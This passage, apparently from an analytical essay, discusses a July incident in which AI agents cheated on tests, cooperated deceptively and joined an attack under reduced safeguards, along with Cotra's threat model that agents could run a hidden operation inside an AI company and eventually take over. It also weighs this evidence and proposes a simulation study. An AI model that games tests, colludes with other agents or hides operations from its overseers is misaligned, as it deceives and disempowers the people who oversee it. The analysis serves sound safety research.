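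Cotra is much more worried about what could follow. Six months before the July incident, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent altering a test or looking up answers. In July, more agents cooperated more closely, pursued more ambitious goals and practised more deception. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. From there, they might influence how later systems are developed and eventually gain control of much more. She says the incident feels more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full takeover.

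This is an argument from a trend, one of the things Shah asked for, but the trend is hard to measure. The July agents worked under reduced safeguards, many had impossible tasks, and there were far more of them than in the earlier cases. We don't know how much of the change came from these conditions and how much from the models. More importantly, none of the trends Cotra describes concerns how much harm the agents were willing to cause. Her evidence is stronger for the prediction that agents will cooperate in hidden and prohibited projects than for the prediction that they will go on to disempower people.

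METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both questions. Researchers could approach the first by recreating the incident in a simulation and gradually increasing the harm the attack would do to other people. If fewer agents joined as the harm increased, that would support Thorstad's expectation, whereas a constant number would make it harder to argue that higher stakes would stop them. The test would be informative only if the agents believed the harm was real.
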